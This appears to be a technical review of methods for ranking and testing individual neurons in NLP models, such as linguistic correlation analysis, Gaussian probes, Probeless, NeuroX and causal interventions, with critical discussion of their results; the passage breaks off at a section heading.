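The L1 penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size. It therefore sets weights that contribute little to zero and leaves a short list of neurons. The L2 penalty pushes in proportion to a weight's size, so it shrinks large weights and barely changes small ones.

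This difference matters most when neurons duplicate one another. Suppose two neurons always have the same value and the classifier needs a combined weight of 2. The L1 penalty is the same for weights of 2 and 0 as for weights of 1 and 1, so if one neuron is even slightly more useful than the other, it tends to get all the weight. The L2 penalty is 4 for weights of 2 and 0 but only 2 for weights of 1 and 1, so the weight spreads evenly. Dalvi and colleagues used both penalties, a combination called the elastic net, because they expected some neurons to encode a property alone and others to share one in groups.

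They tried a range of penalty strengths on English part-of-speech tags. Without penalties, the classifier reached 94.0% accuracy. Setting $\lambda_1$ to 0.01 cut this to 47.7%, whereas the same value for $\lambda_2$ lowered accuracy by less than three points. They settled on 0.00001 for both, which gave 93.4%.

The third step turns the weights into a ranking. For each tag, the algorithm sorts the neurons by absolute weight and calculates each neuron's share of the tag's total, or "weight mass". It then sets a low threshold, such as 1%, and lists the fewest top neurons for each tag whose shares add up to that threshold. The algorithm raises the threshold in small steps to 100%, each time adding the selected neurons that are not yet listed. Neurons added early count as the most important.

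Here is an example with four neurons and two tags:

| Neuron | Weight for "noun" | Share | Weight for "verb" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 45% | −0.7 | 7% |
| B | −4.0 | 40% | 4.0 | 40% |
| C | −1.0 | 10% | 5.0 | 50% |
| D | 0.5 | 5% | 0.3 | 3% |

At a threshold of 1%, neuron A is enough for nouns and neuron C is enough for verbs, so both enter the ranking. B enters next, at 46%, when A's share of the weight is no longer enough for nouns. D enters only at 96%, because A, B and C together hold 95% of the weight for nouns. The ranking is therefore A and C, then B, then D.

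Ranking the neurons by the sum of their absolute weights would have put B first, with 8.0, ahead of C with 6.0 and A with 5.2. The algorithm instead lists every tag's strongest neuron early, which is useful when there are dozens of tags and each needs some neurons of its own. But it can undervalue a neuron like B, which it ranks third of the four. The classifier's choice depends only on the difference between the two tags' scores, and raising B by one unit changes that difference by 8, more than the same increase in any other neuron would.

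### Masking and retraining

Dalvi and colleagues checked their rankings in two ways. In the masking test, they kept the trained classifier and set all neurons except a chosen group to zero. In the retraining test, they trained a new classifier on the chosen group alone. They ran both tests on the translation model and an LSTM language model. The table gives the accuracy on English parts of speech, in per cent.

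| Neurons kept | Translation, masked | Translation, retrained | Language model, masked | Language model, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Top 20% | 84.1 | 91.2 | 72.4 | 89.4 |
| Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 | 54.2 | 85.8 |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5 | 87.2 | 24.7 | 79.2 |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 | 18.4 | 62.4 |

In the translation model, the top 10% of neurons beat the bottom 10% by 54 points after masking but by only 8.5 points after retraining. The masking gap is large because the bottom neurons are, by definition, the ones to which the original classifier gave tiny weights, so it has little to base its predictions on when only those neurons remain. Its score of 15.8% is close to the 14.3% it got when very strong penalties had wiped out its weights, probably by giving every word the same tag. The masking test therefore confirms that the algorithm has sorted the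 weights sensibly, but it is weak evidence of how much information the bottom neurons carry.

Retraining gives those neurons new weights. A neuron may have had a tiny weight only because another neuron carried the same information, and in that case it becomes useful once the other is removed. The top neurons also gain from retraining, because their old weights were tuned to work with the 1,800 neurons the test removed. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that information about parts of speech is spread unevenly across the encoder, with more of it in the top neurons. The retraining results support this conclusion much better than the masking results do.

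The retrained gap averages 25.5 points in the language models and 12.8 in the translation models, across English, French and German part-of-speech tags and English semantic tags. The researchers speculate that translation models spread information more widely, but note that the translation encoder reads in both directions and the language model in only one. Without German, whose language model has a gap of 45.5 points, the language models' average falls to 18.8.

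A baseline that gives each English word its most frequent tag is right 91.6% of the time, less than two points below the classifier with all 2,000 neurons. The classifier could therefore get most of its accuracy by recognising words rather than their grammatical role in a sentence. The margin is wider for semantic tags, where the classifier scores 90.1% and the baseline 84.2%. For French morphology, the classifier on the translation model does worse than the baseline, at 88.0% against 89.5%.

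Some of the top-ranked neurons seem specific to one property. Neuron 1902 in the translation model takes high positive values on third-person present verbs such as "Supports" and high negative values on past-tense verbs such as "misappropriated". Neuron 1925 responds most strongly to the names of months, although "presidential" is also among its top ten words. The top words for neuron 1960 are mostly negations ("no", "neither", "nothing"), but they also include "whether" and "appeal".

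The method also ranks neurons for each tag separately, which shows which neurons different tags share. Some neurons ranked high for all forms of adjective and others only for comparatives or superlatives. When the researchers used a more detailed set of tags, one neuron for the future tense corresponded to several neurons for singular and plural future forms. They take this as evidence that the model represents a hierarchy of linguistic properties. But the tags themselves form a hierarchy, since every plural future verb is a future verb, so accurate classifiers would probably share some neurons anyway.

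The neurons that best predict a tag are not the ones that matter most for translation. Ablating neurons from the top of the part-of-speech or semantic ranking damaged translation less than ablating from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than ablating from the bottom of it.

### The same method on BERT

In *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2022) applied linguistic correlation analysis to BERT and two related transformers, RoBERTa and XLNet. For each word, they joined the outputs of all 13 layers into one list of 9,984 hidden-state dimensions, so that a single classifier weighted dimensions from all layers together.

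They also chose the penalties more systematically, by maximising the score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{bottom}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{penalised}})$$

Here $A_{\text{top}}$ and $A_{\text{bottom}}$ are the accuracies when the classifier keeps only the top or bottom 20% of neurons, $A_{\text{free}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without penalties, and $A_{\text{penalised}}$ is the accuracy with the penalties under test. The first part rewards a ranking that separates useful neurons from useless ones, and the second keeps the penalties from costing too much accuracy. One side effect is that the procedure selects for a large gap between top and bottom neurons, so finding such a gap afterwards is weaker evidence that the ranking is good.

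In BERT, the top 20% of neurons labelled parts of speech with 90.2% accuracy when the rest were masked, compared with 28.5% for a random 20% and 16.9% for the bottom 20%. Selecting neurons by the size of their weights, without the tag-by-tag procedure, gave 67.9%, so the procedure helps the classifier stay accurate after masking. As with the translation model, retraining removed most of the difference between top and bottom neurons.

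Durrani and colleagues also counted how many of the selected neurons came from each layer. Neurons that predict a word's suffix are mostly in the first two layers, while those that predict its detailed syntactic role, or CCG supertag, are mostly in the higher layers. The selected neurons are spread more evenly across layers in BERT than in XLNet. After further training on tasks such as sentiment classification, the linguistic neurons shifted towards lower layers in RoBERTa and XLNet but not in BERT.

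The broad pattern agrees with earlier studies that trained a separate classifier on each layer. The exact layer of a given neuron is less certain, because the same dimension can have nearly the same value in neighbouring layers. The penalties then help determine which of several near-copies gets the weight. The paper lists RoBERTa's dimension 750 as a gerund neuron in both layer 1 and layer 2. This could be a numbering error, but it would also be expected if both layers contained the same information. The neuron's top five words are "exciting", "turning", "seeing", "owning" and "bonuses".

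### Classifiers that use a single neuron

In linguistic correlation analysis, a neuron's rank depends on which other neurons the classifier can use. Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each neuron alone with a Gaussian mixture model. For each label, the model fits a bell curve to the neuron's activations on words with that label. It then gives a new word the label whose curve best matches its activation, allowing for how common each label is. These models are quick to fit, so it is practical to fit one for every neuron.

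Parentheses gave the clearest results. In 13 of the 15 translation models, the best neuron for detecting words inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets had an F1 score between 0.54 and 0.76, while the second-best scored between 0.25 and 0.44. The highest score came from neuron 159 in an English–Chinese model, where the second-best neuron scored 0.38. In the other two models, one English–French and one English–Arabic, the best neurons scored 0.37 and 0.38, only 0.02 above the second-best. These two models have the same design as the others and learned from different parts of the same corpus. Whether a single neuron tracks parentheses can therefore vary between training runs, even when the task is the same.

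The tense neuron in the English–Arabic model had an F1 of 0.56. It made understandable mistakes, activating weakly on plural nouns such as "videos" and "punishments", which end in "s" like present-tense verbs. The model builds its word vectors from letters, so it is sensitive to endings. The English–Arabic neuron and its best matches in the other translation models, 15 neurons in total, all ranked among the five best tense detectors in their own models, and nine ranked first.

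For noun phrases, the classifier had to decide whether a word begins a phrase, continues one or lies outside. The best neuron in each translation model predicted this correctly 64% to 79% of the time, highest in an English–Spanish model and lowest in an English–Chinese one. This is harder to predict than a word's tense or number because the same noun can begin one phrase and continue another. Bau and colleagues do not report the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, so it is hard to tell how good 64% is.

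A single-neuron test also misses properties that depend on a combination of neurons. If one neuron tracks nouns and another tracks plurals of any kind, neither accurately detects plural nouns, although the two together would.

### The Gaussian probe

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, looked for small sets of hidden-state dimensions that predict a property well together. They distinguish this "intrinsic" probing, which examines how a representation encodes a property, from "extrinsic" probing, which shows only that the property is there. Let $h_C$ be a word's vector restricted to a set of dimensions $C$, and let $v$ be a value of the property, such as "past" for tense. They wanted the set of at most $k$ dimensions that gives the correct values the highest probability on text that the probe has not seen:

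$$C^\star = \underset{|C| \leq k}{\mathrm{argmax}} \; \sum_{n} \log p(v_n \mid h_C^{(n)})$$

There are far too many sets of dimensions to try them all. A greedy search tries fewer by starting with the best single dimension and repeatedly adding whichever other dimension improves the score most. But an ordinary probe must be retrained for every candidate set, so choosing 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions would take roughly 38,400 training runs for each property.

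The solution was a probe that they could train once and then apply to any set of dimensions. For each value $v$, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, to the vectors of all words with that value. It has a mean vector $\mu_v$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$, which records how the dimensions vary together. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(v \mid h_C) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h_C \mid \mu_{v,C}, \Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h_C \mid \mu_{v',C}, \Sigma_{v',C})}$$

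where $p(v)$ is how common the value is. If a vector follows a Gaussian distribution, any subset of its entries does too. To get the parameters for a subset, one simply deletes the entries of $\mu_v$ and the rows and columns of $\Sigma_v$ that belong to the other dimensions. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call a probe with this property decomposable.

Unlike a ranking by weights, this method passes over a near-copy of a dimension it has already chosen, because the copy improves the score very little. A dimension outside the chosen set may therefore still contain plenty of information about the property.

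Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the probe to the final layer of multilingual BERT and to fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They covered 36 languages and properties such as tense, number, gender and case. Their main measure was mutual information, scaled so that 0 means the dimensions carry no information about the property and 1 means they determine it completely. They preferred it to accuracy, which can be misleading. In Latin, for example, the probe and a baseline that always guessed the most common value were both right slightly more than 65% of the time.

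On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions were enough to capture most of the information the probe could find, compared with about 10 for fastText. With two dimensions, fastText scored 0.306, roughly twice BERT's score, but with 50 dimensions the difference shrank to 0.053. Two BERT dimensions separated most English present-tense verbs from past-tense ones. Like Durrani and colleagues' count of 400 neurons, these numbers depend on the choice of axes.

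The probe assumes that the activations for each value follow a Gaussian distribution, but some do not. Adding a dimension to a set can never reduce the true information it contains, yet the probe's estimate sometimes fell as the set grew. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore reported the highest estimate for any subset of the chosen dimensions, which makes their figures lower bounds. They also found two fastText dimensions that are informative about number in Portuguese, but the probe did not favour them because their joint distribution does not fit a Gaussian. The probe can therefore miss informative neurons as well as redundant ones.

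A later comparison confirmed that the assumption causes problems mainly in larger sets. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) introduces probes that share one set of parameters across all subsets of dimensions. The Gaussian probe tended to be more accurate for small sets, but the new probes did much better as the number of dimensions grew. They also generally beat the linear probe of Dalvi and colleagues.

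Torroba Hennigen and colleagues argue that choosing dimensions by how well they predict should be more reliable than choosing them by weight, because weights also depend on the penalties, the scale of each neuron's activations and how much neurons overlap.

### The survey and the NeuroX toolkit

*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2022) sorts methods for interpreting neurons into five groups: visualisation, corpus-based methods, probing, causation-based methods and a miscellaneous category. The review compares methods by their inputs and outputs, by how many neurons they can handle, and by whether they describe a neuron's behaviour on one example or over a whole body of text. Linguistic correlation analysis and the Gaussian probe are both probing methods.

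*Discovering Salient Neurons* covers similar topics, with a focus on one method. Durrani and colleagues argue that visualisation is too slow for thousands of neurons but works well on a short list produced by ranking. Corpus-based methods, which compare a neuron's activations with the labels directly, avoid some of the problems of training a classifier, but they do not select groups of neurons that encode a property together. Durrani and colleagues also acknowledge that finding linguistic information in neurons does not show whether the model uses it to make predictions.

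*NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2018) describes a graphical program that much the same group built for this research. A user loads one or more trained models, and the program ranks their neurons in one of three ways: by simple statistics of a single model, such as variance; by correlation across models; or by linguistic correlation analysis. The user can then select a neuron, see its activations on a text and its top words, and set it to zero or another value to see how the translation changes.

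Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani (2023), in *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models*, present a redesigned version as a Python library. The earlier program worked with only one translation library, while the new one supports all the transformers in Hugging Face's widely used collection. The user supplies a model and a text with labels. Without labels, the user can supply a word list, a search pattern or a short function instead, for example one that marks every word ending in "ing". The library records the activations and combines the pieces of each word into a single value per neuron. It then applies one of these methods:

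| Method | Basis of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | Weights of a classifier with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or both |
| Gaussian probe | How well sets of neurons predict the label, assuming Gaussian activations |
| Probeless | Differences in activation between labels, with no classifier |
| IoU probe | Overlap between the words that strongly activate a neuron and the words with the label |
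| Mean Select | Activation values in the contexts where the property occurs |

Every method ranks all the neurons by their importance for the property. The library can also score a probe, measure how far the rankings from different methods agree, and group similar neurons so users can remove duplicates before probing. Its ablation tool masks the probe's inputs, which tests what information a classifier can extract from the neurons. The graphical program, by contrast, could change neurons inside the translation model and show the effect on the model's output.

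For Hugging Face models, the library's standard extractor records layer outputs, so the "neurons" are hidden-state dimensions. A second extractor lets the user choose any component of a PyTorch model, so the same methods could in principle rank the MLP neurons of a GPT-style model.

NeuroX is still available, but its developers no longer seem to maintain it. The code was last changed on 4 October 2023, according to a December 2025 listing, Good First Issue's *fdalvi/NeuroX*. Ecosyste.ms' *neurox* lists one new issue and no proposed code changes over a year. The newest version on the Python package index is 1.0.9, according to PyPI's *NeuroX Toolkit*, and Ecosyste.ms lists that release as almost four years old. The standard installation command therefore probably installs a version without some of the methods in the 2023 paper, and users who want those methods would need to install the code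 from its repository. The project's website lists papers up to 2025. The project now also includes "latent concept discovery", which extracts concepts from a model's representations, according to *What is NeuroX?* from the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), where much of the group works. Most of the papers since 2024 are about concepts rather than single neurons.

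## Whether classifier-based rankings can be trusted

Dalvi et al., Durrani et al. and Torroba Hennigen et al. each used a classifier to rank neurons, then judged the ranking by the accuracy of the same kind of classifier.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, raise two objections to this procedure. High accuracy may come from a capable classifier rather than a good ranking. Even a good ranking only locates information that a classifier can extract, and the model may not use that information.

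They tested both objections on multilingual BERT and on XLM-R, another multilingual transformer. They treated each of the 768 hidden-state dimensions in a layer as a neuron. The experiments cover nine languages, including Arabic, Finnish, Hindi and Spanish, and 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, gender and case. No language has data for every attribute, but testing the available language-attribute pairs at layers 2, 7 and 12 gives 156 configurations for each model.

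### When a bad ranking beats a good one

Antverg and Belinkov compared the linear ranking, the Gaussian ranking, and a new one called Probeless, which needs no classifier. They simplified the linear ranking by sorting neurons by their average absolute weight across all labels instead of selecting them label by label. They also included the reverse of each ranking and a random ranking, for seven in total. Then they trained a linear probe and a Gaussian probe on the top neurons of each ranking, up to 150 neurons.

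If a probe's accuracy measured the quality of a ranking, any probe with a good ranking should beat any probe with a bad one. This held in almost half of the configurations, where every proper ranking beat the random one and every reversed ranking did worse than random.

The remaining configurations broke the rule in one of two ways. In some, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random or even reversed neurons than the linear probe was with its own top neurons. In others, the Gaussian probe did so badly with its own top neurons that the linear probe beat it with random or reversed ones. In these cases, the Gaussian probe's accuracy sometimes fell as it received more neurons, and could drop below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. It probably failed because it assumes that activations follow a bell curve.

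A fairer comparison keeps the probe fixed and changes only the ranking. All three ranking methods then work to some extent. Both probes were significantly more accurate with top-ranked neurons than with random ones, and significantly less accurate with bottom-ranked ones. But when few neurons were used, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. Its own ranking was better only for larger sets. The Probeless ranking usually gave the lowest accuracy of the three. The first pitfall is therefore a bigger problem for comparisons between published methods than for the rankings themselves.

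### Memorization and selectivity

A probe can do well with badly chosen neurons by memorizing words. If the neurons encode that the current word is "the", the probe can learn from its training examples that "the" is a determiner, even if the neurons encode nothing about determiners in general.

To check whether a probe has learned grammar or memorized words, Antverg and Belinkov used selectivity, a measure Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. The researcher gives each word type a random label, so that "the" might always have label 3 and "house" always label 1, and trains the probe to predict these labels. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones has a selectivity of 10 points,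 while one that scores 90% and 60% has a selectivity of 30. The second probe is less accurate on the real labels, but its accuracy is better evidence that the neurons encode grammar.

Beyond a certain number of neurons, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian probe in every configuration, regardless of which ranking was used to choose the neurons. The Gaussian probe's high accuracy therefore comes partly from memorizing. Memorizing helps most with parts of speech, because pronouns, determiners and other function words form small, fixed sets. The Gaussian probe did win with bad neurons in most part-of-speech configurations. Antverg and Belinkov had already dropped labels with fewer than 100 word types, which removed many function words and made memorization harder.

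A probe with low selectivity may be memorizing, using grammatical information in the neurons, or both, so its accuracy alone cannot show whether the neurons contain that information. The linear probe may memorize too, since it barely beat the most-frequent-tag baseline on English parts of speech.

### Encoded information and used information

The second pitfall would remain even with a perfect probe. BERT may encode a word's gender in a dimension that no later layer uses for gender. To find out which dimensions matter to the model, Antverg and Belinkov changed their values and observed what the model predicted.

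Both the Probeless ranking and the intervention start from class averages. For each value $z$ of an attribute, such as "past" for tense, let $q(z)$ be the average vector of all words with that value. Probeless scores the dimensions by

$$r = \sum_{z,z'} |q(z) - q(z')|$$

with the absolute value taken separately for each dimension. Suppose one dimension averages 0.2 on present-tense verbs and 1.0 on past-tense verbs, while another averages 0.5 and 0.6. The first ranks higher because its averages are further apart.

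The score ignores how much a dimension varies within each class, so a dimension with a wide range can rank high even if the classes overlap heavily. In the paper, the Probeless rankings for grammatical number in Spanish and French share 70 of their top 100 dimensions in layer 7 of multilingual BERT, while two random selections would share 13. The model may well use the same dimensions for both languages, but some of the overlap could also come from dimensions with a wide range, which would tend to rank high in both lists.

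To turn a word with value $z$ into one with value $z'$, the intervention shifts each of the top $k$ dimensions towards the other class:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i \big(q_i(z') - q_i(z)\big)$$

The coefficient $\alpha_i$ falls from a maximum $\beta$ for the highest-ranked dimension towards zero for the lowest. The later layers then process the altered vector and predict a word. Because no word in the input is hidden, the model would normally reproduce the original word.

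A changed prediction shows that the later layers use the altered dimensions, but not that they use them for the attribute in question. Antverg and Belinkov therefore counted how often the prediction had the "correct lemma, wrong value", where a lemma is the dictionary form of a word. If an intervention on tense turns "makes" into "made", it counts, because only the tense has changed. "Make" doesn't count, and neither does "prepared", which is a different verb. They ran this test in English, Spanish and French.

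For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the top 50 dimensions in the Probeless ranking produced the right lemma with the wrong gender in 37% of cases. The total error rate was 49%, so about a quarter of the errors were of some other kind. The gap between these two rates was generally larger for Probeless than for the other rankings, and Probeless tends to select dimensions that the model also uses for other attributes.

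Setting the same 50 dimensions to zero had almost no effect: the error rate was 1%, and none of the errors were of the right kind. In most configurations, the researchers could zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at layers 7 and 12, without increasing errors. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and", and once 600 to 700 dimensions had been zeroed, it produced meaningless punctuation. Zeroing the lowest-ranked dimensions first sometimes did more damage than zeroing the highest-ranked ones first.

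These results do not show that the model ignores hundreds of dimensions. Setting a dimension to zero may have little effect because its usual value is close to zero, or because other dimensions carry the same information. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, describe a clear case of this redundancy in six MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, which promote words starting with a vowel after "an". With almost all the other MLP neurons in their layers switched off, removing any one of the six barely changed the predictions, but removing all six changed them drastically.

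The next table compares the three rankings when Antverg and Belinkov shifted dimensions instead of zeroing them. It gives the share of predictions that had the correct lemma but the wrong value at the point where shifting more dimensions stopped helping, with the number of dimensions in brackets.

| Model, attribute and layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, Spanish gender, 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
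| Multilingual BERT, Spanish number, 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Multilingual BERT, English tense, 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Multilingual BERT, English number, 12 | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| XLM-R, English tense, 12 | 35% (50) | 15% (130) | 19% (50) |
| Spanish-only BERT, Spanish number, 2 | 57% (30) | 57% (30) | 61% (30) |

The rankings' order is nearly the reverse of their order in the probing tests. Probeless, usually third in those tests, does best in most configurations of multilingual BERT and the single-language models, and is about level with the linear ranking in XLM-R. The Gaussian ranking, which was the best at picking small sets of neurons for a probe, is usually last. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same, and that Probeless is better at finding the information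 the model uses.

The first conclusion is sound, but the second is weaker than it looks because the intervention favours Probeless. It shifts each dimension in proportion to the difference between the class averages, and Probeless ranks dimensions by that same difference. For an attribute with two values, shifting the top 50 Probeless dimensions therefore moves the vector further than shifting any other 50. The linear ranking may benefit too, since it usually shares more top dimensions with Probeless than the Gaussian ranking does. A fairer test would shift every set of dimensions by the same total distance.

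The shifts are also very large. The researchers set $\beta$ to 8 because small values rarely changed the attribute. In the tense example above, this would move the top dimension from 0.2 to 6.6, far above the past-tense average of 1.0. Changing a word's gender while keeping its lemma is still good evidence that these dimensions affect how later layers process gender. But it doesn't show that the ordinary differences between masculine and feminine words in these 50 dimensions determine the model's output.

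The gap between encoded and used information also appears when researchers replace whole vectors with natural values. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used probes on the last token of a prompt to predict which animal a model would name in its next sentence. The probes reached an F1 of nearly 0.6 for Qwen3-8B. The researchers then replaced that token's activations at every layer with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. The model switched to the second animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

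### Agreement between six methods

Changing a model's activations takes more work than training a probe, and there is no list of correct neurons to compare a ranking with. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) suggests instead judging a ranking by how well it agrees with those from other methods, on the assumption that neurons several methods select are more likely to be informative.

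They compared six ways of ranking neurons in BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Three train the same linear classifier with different penalties: L1 alone ("Lasso"), L2 alone ("Ridge"), or both (linguistic correlation analysis). The others are the Gaussian probe, Probeless and an overlap method, which marks the words on which a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold, then divides the number of marked words that have the label by the number of words that are marked, labelled or both.

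To show why they distrusted accuracy, Fan and colleagues first trained a classifier for each part of speech. Each classifier had to tell words with that tag from an equal number of other words, so guessing would be right half the time. The first two columns of the table give the accuracy with the top 30 and top 100 neurons, averaged over BERT's layers. The last two give the agreement scores, averaged over lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons from three layers.

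| Method | Accuracy, 30 neurons | Accuracy, 100 neurons | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Lasso | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Overlap | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Linguistic correlation analysis | not given | not given | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Gaussian | not given | not given | 0.086 | 0.169 |
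| Random neurons | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

A classifier using 100 random neurons reaches an accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for selected neurons. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier memorizes. It could also mean that many of BERT's dimensions carry some information about parts of speech, and we can't distinguish these explanations without a test on random labels. Either way, accuracy with 100 neurons is a poor measure of how well a method chose them. With 30 neurons the gap is 10 to 14 points, so a test with few neurons is more informative.

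AvgOverlap compares a method's top neurons with those of each other method. For each pair of lists, it divides the number of neurons in both by the number in at least one, then averages the results. NeuronVote also accounts for order by having each of the other methods give the most points to its first neuron and fewer to each one after it. The neurons with the most points form a combined list, and a method's score is its overlap with that list. Probeless ranks first on both measures, ahead of linguistic correlation analysis, which some of the same researchers had developed.

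The abstract states that the methods share "over 60%" of their rankings, while the average overlap is at most 0.27. The figures differ partly because the higher one describes the most similar pairs. Linguistic correlation analysis shared up to 66% of its top neurons with Probeless and up to 64% with Lasso, whereas Ridge shared at most 29% with any other method. The two figures also use different denominators. If two lists of 50 neurons share 33, they have 66% in common, but they contain 67 different neurons in total, so their overlap by the AvgOverlap formula is 0.49.

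Agreement between closely related methods is weak evidence. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and lower the score of a method that finds something different. To check, they compared Probeless with linguistic correlation analysis under 15 combinations of the other four methods. Probeless scored higher in 12. The other three combinations all included Lasso, which is nearly the same method as linguistic correlation analysis. The lobby effect is therefore real, but it does not explain why Probeless came first.

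A bias shared by all six methods is harder to rule out, because they all look for a statistical link between activations and the same labels on the same text. If nouns tend to be rarer words than other parts of speech, a neuron that tracks word frequency could rank high for nouns under every method. Agreement among the methods makes it less likely that a neuron was chosen because of a quirk of one classifier, but it cannot show that the model uses that neuron for nouns.

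Disagreement also does not prove a method wrong. The Gaussian ranking's low scores are partly expected, because it skips near-copies of neurons it has already selected, and another good method may select a different copy.

### Comparing methods by their causal effects

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) places probing between activation statistics, which need little compute, and causal tests, which need a lot. It recommends the methods that need less compute mainly for finding candidates. Several recent studies use causal tests directly, comparing methods by how the selected units affect a model's output. These studies test ways to choose neurons other than the linear and Gaussian rankings, including some that rely on activations alone.

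*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which "neuron" means any dimension of a hidden vector, as in the BERT studies. One of its tasks is to find where a model represents a city's continent, country or language. Suppose the model reads a sentence about Paris, and the researcher replaces the dimensions thought to represent the continent with their values from a sentence about Tokyo. If those dimensions are the right ones, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still answer that its language is French. The inserted values come from real text, so this test avoids the extreme values that a $\beta$ of 8 can produce.

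The researchers chose dimensions by training a mask that switches each one on or off, optimizing it so that the replacement had the intended effect. For continents in Llama-3.1 8B, the chosen dimensions passed the test 68% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 53% for replacing the whole vector. Units from sparse autoencoders, chosen by the same procedure, scored 64%. Distributed alignment search, which learns new directions for the task that can each combine many dimensions, did best at 75%. Ordinary dimensions are therefore useful units, though not the best ones, and the scores are for sets of dimensions rather than single neurons. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) later improved on the benchmark's unsupervised methods with units that describe which region of the space an activation vector falls in.

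For MLP neurons, a ranking based only on activations can do worse than chance. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) compared two methods of finding neurons in LLaMA2-7B that matter for a particular language. An existing method, LAPE, selects neurons by how often they activate in each language, while their own traces the model's output back to the neurons that contributed to it. They then set the selected neurons to zero and gave the model a multiple-choice test in the same language.

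| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Selected by LAPE | 45.8% | 34.1% | 38.3% |
| Same number at random | 42.5% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Selected by CRANE | 34.8% | 33.1% | 22.3% |

The LAPE neurons mattered less than random ones in all three languages. CRANE did much better for English and Vietnamese, but its Chinese neurons also mattered less than random ones. Disabling its Vietnamese neurons lowered the English score to 35.2%, almost as far as disabling its English neurons did, so they matter but aren't very specific to Vietnamese. The tests have four answer choices, and the model's Chinese and Vietnamese scores were not far above chance to begin with.

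Such methods miss important neurons, perhaps partly because they count only positive activations. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), 63% to 72% of the neurons identified for English had a negative average activation on English text. A method that selects neurons for frequent positive activation cannot find them. The paper also gives some causal support for the idea behind the voting scores, since the neurons that two different methods both selected had the strongest effects.

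The largest of these comparisons also favours scores that consider the output. Shilov and colleagues used eight scores to pick the top five neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B for a million prompts, then grouped neurons that often appeared together. Their main score multiplies a neuron's activation $h$ by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in $h$ would alter the probability $p$ of the model's top prediction:

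$$\left| h \, \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h} \right|$$

The researchers counted a group of neurons as explaining a prompt if removing the group substantially changed the prediction and if the prediction survived when they kept the group but removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers. Groups found with the main score explained 9.94% of about 850,000 test prompts, and those found with the gradient alone explained 6.31%. Groups found with three scores based only on activations explained 2.5% to 2.7%, slightly less than the 2.9% for groups whose members the researchers had shuffled at random.

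## Redundancy, and focused versus distributed encoding

Ranking neurons by importance does not show how many of them matter, so researchers have also counted how many neurons a classifier needs to recognise a property, and how many it can do without. A property's encoding is focused if it involves only a few neurons and distributed if it involves many. Neurons are redundant if removing them loses no information that a given test measures.

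### Neuron counts for single tags

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi and colleagues counted neurons for individual tags in their translation models. For each tag, they found the smallest number of neurons that together held 25% of the linear classifier's total weight for that tag. Months of the year needed a couple of neurons. Sentence-ending punctuation, adverbs such as "when" and "where", and German postpositions needed fewer than ten each. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen, and the tag for locations was also very distributed.

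The categories with low neuron counts are closed classes, which have few members and rarely gain new ones. The low counts may have more to do with vocabulary than with grammar, since a classifier can identify months by recognising twelve words but would have to recognise thousands to identify nouns.

If all 2,000 neurons had equal weights, a tag would need 500 of them to reach the 25% threshold, so even nouns are fairly concentrated by this measure. But the counts leave out the neurons that carry the other three quarters of the weight, so the two or so neurons the classifier relies on most for months may not be enough to identify months on their own.

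### The search for a minimal set

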